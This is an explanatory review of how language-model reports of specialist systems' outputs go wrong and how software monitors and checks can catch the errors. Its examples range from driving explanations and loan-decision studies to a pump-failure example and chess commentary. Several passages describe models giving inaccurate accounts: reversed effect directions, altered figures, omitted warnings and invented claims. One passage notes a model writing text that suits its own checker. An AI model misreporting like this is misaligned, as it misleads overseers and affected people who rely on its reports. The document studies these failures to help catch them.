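Lane data helped every judge, mainly by reducing false alarms. The car makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, and only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, was almost fast enough to check each one. But Jev also raised more false alarms than any other judge given lane data. Checking less often may be enough, since successive plans overlap.

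Waiting for two alarms in a row also reduces false alarms, but it misses more mismatches. With Qwen as the judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, while the share of mismatches found fell from 88% to 60%.

The numbers don't include the cyclist, so the monitor can check whether the car slowed, but not whether it slowed for the cyclist. The explanation would also pass if the car had slowed for a bend. Missing data causes false alarms too. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, Qwen flagged this as a mismatch because the car sped up slightly, although Qwen had no data on the distance between the two vehicles.

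People rated 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. When given lane data, every judge flagged all seven unsafe mismatches. But most mismatched paths were safe, so even with Claude Opus 5.5, 18 of the 25 alarms were for safe paths.

Yu and colleagues also left the least reliable sentences out of the test. They began with 150 pairs and removed 50 in which the sentence described the scene wrongly, proposed something unsafe or did not make sense. Only 16 of 42 sentences about changing lanes passed this check, compared with 61 of 75 about staying in lane. They had chosen the scenes for variety, so these rates may not apply to everyday driving.

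A monitor in a real car would also receive the bad sentences that the researchers removed. In one of them, Alpamayo-1.5 proposed moving left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. If the path did exactly that, it would match the sentence, and the monitor would not raise an alert. Of the 17 unsafe paths among the original 150 pairs, 8 came with sentences that were removed.

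## Do human readers notice when a report is wrong?

Software can compare a driving model's words with its planned path, but most reports go straight to a person. That person might not notice that the report contradicts the record, or that the specialist system was wrong. Experiments with loan decisions and bike rentals tested whether people notice a system's errors when they can ask for explanations. An experiment with simulated rescue agents tested whether people notice invented claims in the explanations.

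### Explanations that talk people out of correct answers

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 306 people who judged loan applications online (XAI is short for explainable AI). Each participant judged ten applications, each with 11 features such as income, loan amount and credit history. For each application, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI model's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

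The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 61 or 62:

- **Control:** the prediction without an explanation.
- **Dashboard:** five types of explanation to browse, including SHAP values and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction.
- **Chatbot with buttons:** the same explanations, which participants requested by choosing from set questions.
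- **Chatbot with comparison:** the same chatbot, which also compared the explanations with the three features that had mattered most to the participant.
- **GPT-4:** a chatbot that answered typed questions in its own words, using the same five explanation methods as tools.

In the GPT-4 group, a language model described other software's output to the person making the decision, so this group's situation is the closest to that of an overseer who relies on a model's reports.

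He and colleagues measured how often participants accepted the model's prediction when their own first answer was wrong, and how often they kept their first answer when the prediction was wrong. Someone who always followed the model would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

| Group | Agreed with the model | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct final answers |
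|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot with comparison | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four types of explanation made people significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice, and only the chatbot with buttons made them significantly better at accepting correct advice. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and all of them did worse than if they had accepted every prediction.

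The GPT-4 group rejected wrong advice significantly less often than the dashboard group, but not significantly less often than the other chatbot groups. The study is therefore evidence that GPT-4 made overreliance worse than a dashboard did, but it can't separate the effect of GPT-4's wording from that of conversation in general. Rushing doesn't explain the overreliance, since the GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the control group.

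According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding and increased trust, but the statistical tests give this little support. Participants with a chatbot did not report significantly better understanding than those with the dashboard. Participants who received explanations found the model more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but the chatbot did not improve these ratings significantly over the dashboard. Two other measures of trust showed no significant effect.

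The GPT-4 group also did worst on the one objective measure of understanding. This measure compared the three features participants gave as their main reasons with the features that had the largest SHAP values. Someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score badly, but the GPT-4 group agreed with the model in 89% of cases, so many participants seem to have accepted its predictions without knowing which features mattered most. GPT-4 may also have misreported some SHAP values, as language models did in the loan letters, and none of the study's measures compared its answers with the tools' output.

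### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people overestimate how well they understand something, such as how a zip works, until they have to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. He et al. suggest that explanations of an AI model can create the same illusion. A reader who has seen several sensible reasons for a prediction may feel able to judge it and so stop looking for mistakes. Fluent answers from a language model could strengthen that feeling.

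The evidence for an illusion of understanding is indirect. Participants who felt they understood the system, found its explanations useful or trusted it also tended to rely on it too much, but the researchers did not measure whether participants understood it less well than they thought. They could have asked participants to rate their understanding, then had them predict the model's decisions on new applications and compared the two.

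The GPT-4 group accepted more wrong advice than any other group, even though it trusted the model slightly less than the other groups with explanations did. This fits the theory poorly, but the difference in trust was not significant, and some participants may have been tired after an hour. The GPT-4 group was also added later and was not part of the registered study plan, so a new study should test the result before designers rely on it.

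### Finding the weak spots of a faulty model

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested more directly whether conversation helps people find a model's errors. They trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals but deliberately gave it too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

The 42 participants knew that the model was imperfect. They practised on 16 examples, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the correct answer after each one. Everyone could see charts showing how each feature affected the prediction. One group could also ask a language model about the charts, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants then made new predictions without help or feedback, for a bonus of up to £8, and answered questions about how the model worked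 and where it was unreliable.

| Measure | Language model | Fixed questions and answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in bikes | 100.7 | 97.9 | The faulty model: 120.6 |
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% | Guessing: 20% |
| Correct answers about where it was unreliable | 34% | 31% | Guessing: 17% |

Participants made significantly better predictions than the model, but the type of help made no significant difference. As in the loan study, conversation did not improve people's decisions. The paper does not report reliance, so it neither supports nor contradicts the finding that a language model increases overreliance.

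Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change the result much, but their published figures are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 10 bikes in favour of the language model to 15 in favour of the fixed answers. The total improvement over the faulty model was 21 bikes, so a useful effect in either direction remains possible. Participants also made little use of the help, which would hide any benefit.

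People outperformed the model here, unlike in the loan study, because they had a warning, practice with feedback and a familiar subject, since most people can guess that fewer cyclists go out in strong wind. Even so, they could identify only about a third of the model's weak spots. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have improved the predictions through common sense without understanding the model. Common sense is much less help to someone overseeing a protein predictor.

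### Invented claims that did not seem to matter

Both of these studies mainly tested whether people noticed a bad prediction. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the PHREEQC researchers) examined false statements in the explanations themselves. Its simulation has 20 rooms and two software agents, a medic that rescues victims and an engineer that clears rubble. The agents follow one of three strategies: exploring every room first, dealing with rubble and victims as they find them, or following a fixed route.

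The 29 participants, mostly university students, watched an animation of an agent's movements and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false, and predicted again. Comparing the two predictions measures simulatability, which is how much a report improves a reader's predictions of a system's behaviour. In a separate task, participants chose the more helpful explanation from each pair.

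There were four types of explanation:

- **Decision path:** a language model's explanation, based on a list of the conditions that led to the agent's move. The list came from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent.
- **Examples:** a language model's explanation, based on samples of what the agent had observed and done.
- **Template:** the list of conditions itself, in fixed sentences.
- **Expert:** an explanation written by a person.

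With explanations based on the decision path, the odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high as with the template, the examples or no explanation. The main text and the appendix assign the three odds ratios to different comparisons, but all three are significant. Quadrupling the odds would take a reader from being right half the time to being right 80% of the time. Predictions were not significantly better with the expert's explanations than with those based on the decision path.

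Invented claims had no significant effect on predictions. They made readers like an explanation less only when the alternative was the template, which contained no invented claims. Zhang and colleagues suggest that readers may have found explanations with invented claims no less helpful, or may not have noticed that the claims were invented.

Some interviews support the first reading. Participants recognised that certain explanations did not fit the agent's strategy, but still liked them because they could have been true of another agent. The participants' marks support the second reading. Although the task was to look for false statements, the marks showed no significant connection with the statements that had actually been made up.

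The researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect inventions, which is a stronger claim than their data support. By the published figures, when an explanation contained an invention, the odds that readers marked it as false could have been anywhere from a quarter as high to ten times as high as when it did not. The effect on predictions is also uncertain. Compared with no explanation, an explanation containing inventions could have halved or doubled the odds of a correct prediction.

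A better test would plant false claims that bear directly on the next move. For example, when an engineer is about to go east, the explanation could include the false claim that there is rubble to the west. For comparison, other participants would read the same explanation without that claim.

| Marks the claim as false | Predicts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | West | The invention went unnoticed and misled the reader |
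| No | East | It went unnoticed but did no harm here |
| Yes | East | The reader noticed it and disregarded it |

An invented detail that is harmless in one task may do harm in another. A false statement that a distant room is empty hardly affects a prediction of the agent's next step, but it could mislead a rescue leader deciding where to send people.

Readers' preferences are a poor safeguard too. Participants liked explanations based on examples about as much as those based on the decision path, but made far better predictions with the decision-path explanations. In a separate check of unclear situations, an expert found that the decision-path explanations identified an exploring agent's strategy in 18 of 20 cases, while the example-based ones never did. In those, the language model described the agent as trying to clear rubble or rescue victims, which sounds sensible in a rescue.

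### Why smooth text is harder to doubt

Raw output often contains signs that something is wrong, and turning it into good prose tends to remove them. Some invented examples:

| The record | A reason for doubt | The report |
|---|---|---|
| A wind speed of exactly 0.0 for nine hours | The sensor may be stuck | "The night was calm." |
| A river level measured at 02:10, next to other data from 08:00 | The level is six hours old | "The river is at 3.7 m." |
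| "person, 0.51", with a cut-off of 0.50 | The detector almost left it out | "There is a person at the gate." |
| A wet road, visibility of 10 km and an empty field for ice | Nobody knows whether there is ice | "The road is wet and visibility is good." |

Omissions are harder to notice in prose than in a table, where a missing value leaves an empty cell. A sentence describing a road can leave out the ice without showing that anything is missing. The values in these reports match the record, so a simple check of the numbers would find no errors, but the reports omit exactly the details that would make a reader suspicious.

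A language model's writing also lacks the warning signs that a person's might give, since people who are unsure of a subject often write hesitantly or contradict themselves. None of the three studies tested this effect on its own. Researchers could test it by giving the same faulty output to two groups of trained readers, as a table to one group and as prose to the other, and comparing how many in each group notice the fault.

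A report can restore some of these signs by including the time of each measurement, listing empty fields and linking each statement to its source in the record.

### When a flawed report still helps

An odd value in a table is useful only to someone who can recognise it as odd. Many overseers can't, so their realistic alternative to a flawed report may be a record they don't understand.

The rescue study provides some evidence for this. One of its lists of conditions has 32 lines, such as "room (0,1) doesn't contain rubble", and only the last line mentions the rubble the engineer is heading for. The template reproduced such lists without adding anything. Readers still predicted the agent's moves better with the language model's explanations, some of which contained false claims.

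How many errors can a report contain before it does more harm than good? Suppose an overseer makes the right decision 60% of the time with the raw record, 85% with a correct report and 30% with a wrong one. If *e* is the share of reports that are wrong, the share of right decisions is

0.85 × (1 − *e*) + 0.30 × *e*

If 10% of reports are wrong, the overseer would decide correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with 60% without reports. The reports help on average as long as fewer than about 45% are wrong. But the average treats all decisions as equally important. If most of the wrong reports concern storms, the overseer may decide better on most days and still do worse overall. The average also doesn't help a loan applicant, who receives only one letter and needs the reasons in it to be right.

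Templates and other prewritten text are also alternatives to a raw record. The template in the rescue study was unusually hard to read, and a shorter one might have done better. In the bike study, fixed questions and answers worked about as well as a language model. An expert can check prewritten text once before anyone uses it, while a language model can make a new mistake in any answer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

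The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. For these systems, Article 14 requires human oversight, which is meant to reduce risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and record keeping, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. The European Commission publishes the wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*. The company that provides the system must design it so that overseers can, as far as appropriate:

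- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard the output or stop the system

If the overseer sees only a language model's report, the first and third of these abilities depend on what the report includes. A bank might buy a credit-scoring system that clearly displays which data are missing, then add a language model whose summaries don't mention the missing data. The display would meet a need that Article 14 describes, but the overseer would never see it. Being aware of automation bias is not enough to make up for the lost information. Participants in the bike study knew that the model was faulty, but they usually could not tell where.

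Article 86 entitles people affected by a decision to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the wording in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, must provide this explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Even a clear letter fails that test if it presents a favourable factor as a reason for refusal, because the applicant will dispute the wrong point.

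The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
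| Corresponding requirements for AI in machinery, which includes many robots, under separate machinery rules | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Article 86 | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

Article 14 therefore does not apply yet. The postponement does not mention Article 86, so that article still seems to take effect on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a rejected applicant can rely on Article 86 before then.

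For high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, the Act will apply to operators only if the systems' design changes significantly after those dates. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, this exemption covers everything in the Act except its rules on banned practices, so a bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might not owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86.

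## How can a report be checked against the system's record?

Readers often miss errors in a report, so software has to do part of the checking, which is possible whenever the system's record still exists. The methods differ mainly in how much they leave to a language model. Some never let the model write the values, while others let it write freely and check for errors afterwards.

An invented example makes them easier to compare. A waterworks uses a specialist system to predict whether a pump will fail this month. Its record has eight values:

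| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| risk | 34% |
| vibration | 7.1 mm/s |
| vibration_effect | +12 points |
| service_hours | 2,150 |
| service_effect | +6 points |
| bearing_temp | 68°C |
| temp_effect | −4 points |
| warning | oil sensor offline |

The three effects are SHAP values in percentage points. The reporting model writes:

"The pump has a 34% chance of failing this month. Vibration of 7.1 mm/s adds 12 points to the risk, the 1,250 hours since the last service add 6, and the bearing temperature of 68°C adds 4."

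This report contains three errors. In fact, the temperature lowered the estimate, the pump has run for 2,150 hours since its last service, and the oil sensor is offline. An engineer who trusts the report might try to cool the bearing, postpone the service and never look at the sensor.

### Letting software fill in the values

The surest way to prevent a copying error is to stop the language model from copying. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, present a method called SymGen, in which the model writes the name of a field and software replaces it with the value. For the pump, the model might write:

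```
Vibration of {{ vibration }} mm/s adds {{ vibration_effect }} points
to the risk. The last service was {{ service_hours }} hours ago.
```

The engineer would read "The last service was 2,150 hours ago". The model does not write the number itself, so it cannot swap the digits. The software also keeps track of which field each number came from, so a reader can hover over the number to see its source.

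The other two errors remain possible. The model can still write that the temperature "adds" to the risk when it lowers it. The software would then print "adds −4 points", which looks odd. But if the software drops minus signs so that "lowers the risk by 4 points" reads normally, the wrong sentence becomes "adds 4 points", which also reads normally. The model can also still omit the warning.

A model could also name the wrong field. The researchers measured this on summaries of basketball games, whose records contain 644 fields on average. In summaries of 20 games, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. A simple program that searched the finished text for values from the record chose the right field for only 35–46% of its links. The same number often appears many times in a basketball table, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one the writer meant.

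Writing with references is harder for weaker models. On 32 questions about company finances, the share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66% with GPT-3.5 and from 94% to 88% with GPT-4 when the models wrote with references. One field name, "50DayMovingAverage", caused most of the formatting errors. When software cannot fill in a reference, it prints "undefined" or withholds the text, which is safer than printing an invented figure. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

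Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether the links help people by asking 60 participants to compare game summaries with the underlying tables. About half of the summaries contained a planted error, a number that was off by at most two. With links, participants needed about 2 minutes per summary instead of 2.5 and felt more confident, but they were no more likely to judge correctly whether a summary contained an error.

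A similar approach works for whole documents. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that summarises an industrial shift log for the next crew. In the first version, a language model wrote the entire summary as structured data. Every summary had a valid format, but none had content in every required section.

The developers then checked which summary fields had values that already existed in the log. More than half did, and software now copies those values. The model only makes judgements, such as which section an entry belongs in. If it returns a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the value from the log and records the discrepancy.

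This change raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no equipment problems, which left some sections empty. The developers had the software add an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73% and then 100%.

In the pump example, if software copied the warning into the report, the warning would appear whatever the model wrote. But Microsoft tested its system on only 15 synthetic logs, and the score measures whether each section has content, not whether the model's judgements are right. If the model overlooks a task in the handover notes, the software will apparently state that the review found no tasks. The next crew has less reason to question that statement than an empty section.

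### Tracing every number

If the model does write the numbers, software can look for the source of each one. Rojas and colleagues, who proposed the verification gate for power grids, define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (number of values with |*r* − *z*| ≤ *ε*) / *K*

where *r* is a value in the report, *z* is the value that the trusted tool computed, *ε* is the allowed difference and *K* is the number of values in the report. The allowed difference depends on the quantity, for example one cent for a cost or 1% for the power flowing through a line.

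Six of the seven numbers in the pump report match the record. The other, 1,250, is 900 too low, so the report scores 86%.

A report can score 98% and still contain one dangerous error among its 50 numbers, so a high score doesn't justify releasing it. Rojas and colleagues propose blocking any report that contains even one untraceable number. The system must then state what failed, like the model that had to write a status line after a failed tool call. They also define a safe-failure rate, the share of failed checks after which the system withholds its numbers. If 20 reports fail and the system releases two of them anyway, the rate is 90%.

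Number tracing can't detect when a report gives the wrong direction. The formula rejects the report's 4 because the record contains −4, but it would also reject the correct sentence, "lowers the risk by 4 points", for the same reason. To avoid this false alarm, a program that reads only numbers has to ignore the minus sign, and then it can't detect the error. It can't detect the missing warning either, because it starts from the numbers in the report.

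The formula also requires software to match each number to the correct recorded value. If the software accepts any equal value in the record, the model could swap the effects of vibration and service and still score 100% on those two numbers. The basketball tables show how unreliable such matching becomes in a large record. Field references solve this problem, so the two methods work well together.

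Some wrong numbers contradict others in the same report. In an example from Rojas and colleagues, GPT-4o calculated three related measures of electrical power. It gave an active power of 900 W and an apparent power of 913.2 VA, which imply a reactive power of √(913.2² − 900²), or about 154.7 var, but it reported 100 var. Software can detect such a contradiction without the system's record if someone has programmed the relationship between the three measures.

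A strict gate will also block correct reports, because dates, rounded figures and phrases such as "two of the three pumps" can contain numbers that are not in the record. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of correct numbers, it would block about 18% of correct reports with 20 numbers each. Developers therefore need to test the gate on correct reports as well as faulty ones.

### Extracting the claims and correcting them

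Checking a direction requires some understanding of the sentence. In the work on loan letters, a language model extracted each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text, and a simple program compared them with the SHAP table. This method would score the pump report 2/3 for directions, 2/3 for values and 3/3 for ranks. It would find the wrong direction and the altered number but miss the warning, which is not in the table because it has no SHAP value.

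He and Martens use the result to correct the report. The program's findings go back to the reporting model, which revises its text, and the process repeats until the program finds no errors or reaches a limit. They compared three kinds of feedback:

- **Error type only:** the program names the feature and the kind of error, such as "sign".
- **Rule-based critic:** fixed rules also generate instructions for correcting the error, based on the SHAP table.
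- **Language-model critic:** a language model condenses those instructions into smoother text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially flagged 30 of the 100 reports as faulty. With the simplest feedback, that number fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The table shows how many reports each model still flagged after two revisions.

| Model | Error type only | Rule-based critic | Language-model critic |
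|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 13 |

The first two models could find the correct value themselves once they were told where the error was. The other three did much better with explicit instructions. It made little difference whether those instructions came from the rule-based critic or a language model. In ten comparisons, overall accuracy was higher with the rule-based critic in five, lower in three and equal in two. Since the program already has the right answer, there is little reason to use a language model to rephrase it.

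When He and Martens allowed nine revisions, most models stopped improving after two, and Llama stopped after six. Reports that covered eight features were less accurate than those that covered four, both before and after revision, so longer reports may need more checking.

Explicit instructions can also prevent a correction. One report described four features in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically", which made it sound more important than it was. The critic told the model to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. The sentences were already in the right order, so the model left the misleading phrase in place.

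The counts in the table are not exact. Some of the reports that remained flagged were arguably correct, and the extractor had misread them. The researchers did not look for faulty reports that the extractor had passed, because there were too many to check by hand. The extractor both guided the revisions and measured their success, so a model could improve its score by writing text that is easier for the extractor to parse. Claude, for example, replaced vague wording with phrases such as "the second most impactful factor". That probably helps human readers too, but a separate checker would give a fairer final score.

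### Changing the record to see whether the report changes

Another approach is to test the reporting model instead of a single report. The tester changes a value in the record, asks for a new report and checks whether the text changes accordingly.

Suppose the waterworks does this for each of the eight values. If the model always treats a warm bearing as a risk, it will write "adds 4" whether the record contains −4 or +4. If it always ignores warnings, deleting the warning will make no difference. The reports would then follow six of the eight changes (75%), and the two failures would show why the direction was wrong and the warning was missing. The test could easily miss the swapped digits. If they were a one-off slip, the model would probably copy a new value such as 3,150 correctly.

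A more drastic version of this check replaces the whole specialist system. In *DISSOLVR*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe a system that predicts how well a substance dissolves and uses a language model to explain each prediction. They ran the same 30 prompts on the trained predictor and on an untrained copy with random settings. The copy's SHAP values and decision rules were meaningless, so a language model that relied on general chemistry would have written similar explanations for both.

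Another language model rated the agreement between the two explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 1.83 across four aspects, ranging from 1.37 for the conclusions to 2.53 for the topics covered. Ramani and colleagues conclude that the explanations are strictly faithful to the predictor's evidence.

The test supports the weaker conclusion that the explanations depend on the evidence in some way. A language model that reversed every sign would also write different explanations for the two predictors. The predicted solubility changed too, so a model could have taken that number from the record and invented reasons to fit it. The comparison also lacks a baseline, because the researchers do not report how well two explanations of the same prediction agree. The score of 1.83 with the random predictor would be a large drop from a baseline of 4.5 but almost no change from a baseline of 2.

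Expert ratings could not have shown whether the explanations matched the predictor's SHAP values, because an explanation can sound chemically right without matching them. The researchers also surveyed 22 chemists, who chose the right solubility range in 17.9% of cases, no better than the 20% expected from guessing. The chemists rated the quality of the explanations at 3.75 out of 5 on average, and agreed slightly more with the predictions after reading them.

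Testers can also evaluate a checker by planting known errors in reports and counting how many it finds. Even a perfect result, such as the 60 out of 60 that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' extractor achieved, leaves some doubt, since a checker that misses 2% of faulty reports would still find all 60 in about 30% of such tests. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the testers planted. For the pump, they would need to plant reversed directions, altered numbers and deleted warnings, and report the detection rate for each.

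### Looking for what is missing

To find an omission, a checker has to start from the record and look for each important item in the report. *NEURON* does this for clinical explanations by measuring coverage, the share of the total absolute SHAP value that belongs to features in the report. The pump report mentions all three features, so its coverage is (12 + 6 + 4) / 22, or 100%, despite its three errors. If it had left out the temperature, its coverage would have been 18/22, or 82%.

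*NEURON* also uses a stricter measure, which counts a feature only if its name, value and direction are all correct. The pump report scores 1/3 on this measure, because only the vibration meets it. The clinical explanations had 94% coverage but scored 72% on the stricter measure, so they often mentioned a feature without describing it fully and correctly.

Part of that gap may come from differences between two sets of SHAP values rather than errors in the explanations. The language model wrote 30 explanations from one fixed set, but the researchers compared each explanation with a slightly different, recalculated set.

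Neither measure detects the missing warning. The oil sensor had no SHAP value, but the engineer needs to know that it is offline. A list of mandatory fields solves this problem. If the waterworks requires every report to include the risk and any warnings, software can detect that the example lacks the warning, then block the report or add the warning itself. Someone who understands the decision has to write the list, and it will cover only the needs that this person foresees.

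Fixed questions can check whether a report states facts correctly, as well as whether it includes them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used them to test obituaries of famous scientists that a language model had written from structured data. They wrote one question for each field in the data, such as "Where did X study?" A language model answered using only the obituary, or wrote "Unknown" if the obituary didn't contain the answer, and the researchers compared its answers with the data.

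For obituaries written in the ordinary way, without examples in the prompt, 69% of the answers matched the data exactly and 14% were "Unknown". With two examples, 79% matched and 6% were "Unknown". The "Unknown" answers suggest omissions. The remaining answers include both real errors and correct answers in different words, so a person or a looser comparison has to separate the two.

For the pump, the waterworks could ask one question about each of the eight fields:

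| Result | Fields |
|---|---|
| Same answer from the record and the report | risk, vibration, vibration effect, service effect, bearing temperature |
| Different answers | service hours, temperature effect |
| "Unknown" from the report | warning |

The score is 5/8, and the questions reveal all three errors, but they would not reveal an invented addition. If the report also contained "The motor is in good condition", none of the eight answers would change. To catch that, a checker would also have to look for the source of every statement in the report.

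### When the checker makes the same mistake

Several of these checks use a language model to read the report, and that model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it. For this reason, Rojas and colleagues argue that a language model's review of its own draft is not enough without a separate verification step.

There is some evidence that checking is easier than writing. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* describes EXPLINGO, a system in which one component turns SHAP values into text and another uses a language model to grade the result. Its lead developer, Alexandra Zytek, found that a model that makes a mistake when doing a task often doesn't make one when checking it. This is plausible, since comparing one claim with one row of a table is simpler than writing a whole paragraph. But the grader also made mistakes, since comparative words such as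 "larger" could lead it to mark accurate explanations as wrong.

Using several models helps only to a limited degree. He and Martens had five models from different companies read each report and used the majority's answer, which improved most results. But in 18 cases with Claude as the writer, the majority misread the report, and in four of those all five models were wrong.

All five models were wrong in four of the 18 cases where the majority was wrong. If each model erred independently in 10% of cases, that would happen in only about one in 850 majority errors. The 18 cases may include several versions of the same report, but the difference is too large to ignore. The errors often came from the vague wording that makes features hard to rank, so clearer wording would probably help more than a sixth model. DeepSeek read the difficult cases best, and letting the other models outvote it often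 made the results worse.

Expectations shared by the model that writes a report and the model that checks it are a greater danger than vague wording. Both may treat a warm bearing as a risk, for example. If the checker sees the record and the report together and judges whether they agree, it may accept a report that reverses the direction of an effect because the claim sounds right. It is safer to have the checker extract the report's claims without seeing the record, then have an ordinary program compare those claims with the record. Using a different model for each role should also help. *NEURON* used one model to write its explanations and another to judge them.

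### Cost and choice of checks

Number tracing and mandatory fields need only ordinary software, so they cost almost nothing per report. The simple version of SymGen needs no extra call to a language model. Another version first writes ordinary text and then converts it, which takes about twice as many tokens.

The number of model calls in a correction loop depends on how many reports need revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simplest feedback, 100 reports needed 30 first revisions and 6 second ones, which made 136 texts including the original drafts. Each text took one call to write and one for the extractor to read, for a total of 272 calls, or about 2.7 per report. With five extractors and the same number of revisions, the total would be 816 calls, or about 8 per report, which may be acceptable for a loan letter but too slow for an alarm.

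| Check | Wrong direction | Altered number | Missing warning | Extra model calls per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field references | Missed | Prevented | Missed | 0 or 1 |
| Number tracing | Missed | Found | Missed | 0 |
| Extraction and comparison | Found | Found | Missed | 1, plus any revisions |
| Changing the record | Found if habitual | Missed if a one-off | Found if habitual | None, but a separate test |
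| Weighted coverage | Missed | Missed | Missed | 0 with a word search |
| Mandatory fields | Missed | Missed | Found | 0 |
| Fixed questions | Found | Found | Found | 1 or more |

For the pump, a good combination would be to have software insert the values and the warning, then use an extraction call to check the directions. This would deal with all three errors and add only one call. The waterworks could test the reporting model with changed records before first use, and again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

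Software could also use the sign in the record to choose between "raises" and "lowers", which would make even the extraction call unnecessary for this report. But the more of the text software writes, the more the report resembles a fixed template. A template suits a monthly pump report, which always covers the same fields, better than it suits fault diagnosis.

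## What can be checked when the system leaves no readable reasons?

The pump's record included a SHAP value for each reading, so software could check the reasons in the report as well as the figures. Many systems record no reasons. A chess engine, for example, returns a move, a score for the position and a predicted line of play. If a language model adds that the move "frees the bishop and keeps the king safe", anyone can confirm on the board that the bishop is free, but the record doesn't show why the engine chose the move.

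A neural network leaves traces of its work in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, but nobody can read them directly. Researchers have therefore tried both interpreting the activations with a language model and testing whether a stated reason matches the system's behaviour.

### Chess commentary from an engine's internals

GPT-4o knows the vocabulary of chess but often misjudges positions. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, guided it with the activations of Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural-network engine:

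1. Stockfish 8, an older engine, scored 200,000 positions on named concepts such as king safety.
2. For each concept, the researchers took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring positions and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from Leela's activations.
3. For each move, the classifiers scored the position before and after. The concepts whose scores changed most received priority.
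4. GPT-4o wrote a comment using these concepts and the engine's evaluation.

Five experienced chess players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness was 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 with the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 with both the evaluation and the concepts. Comments by people on a chess forum scored 0.62. The concepts mainly prevented simple mistakes. The error rate for illegal moves and non-existent pieces fell from 0.46 with GPT-4o alone to 0.20, but the rate for wrong overall evaluations stayed about the same (0.32 and 0.34).

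These ratings show whether a comment is true of the board, not whether it gives the engine's reasons. People chose the moves, in online games, and Leela only supplied chess knowledge. Even for Leela's own moves, a classifier might detect the concept of king safety in the activations when king safety played no part in the choice.

### A model that plays and explains

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model directly to Leela's activations and called the combined system QUEEN. It first learned to read the activations by answering questions such as which pieces stand on a certain file, with software supplying the correct answers. It then learned to write explanations from 15,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

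QUEEN then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it chose three promising moves and explained the positions they led to. Another language model combined these texts into one explanation of the original position. Stockfish filtered out the explanations with worse moves, and QUEEN trained on the rest. QUEEN's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale.

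Bhaskar and colleagues judged the explanations in three ways. They assessed the recommended moves by playing strength and used Stockfish to check the predicted lines of play for mistakes. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the prose, including its own, from 1 to 5.

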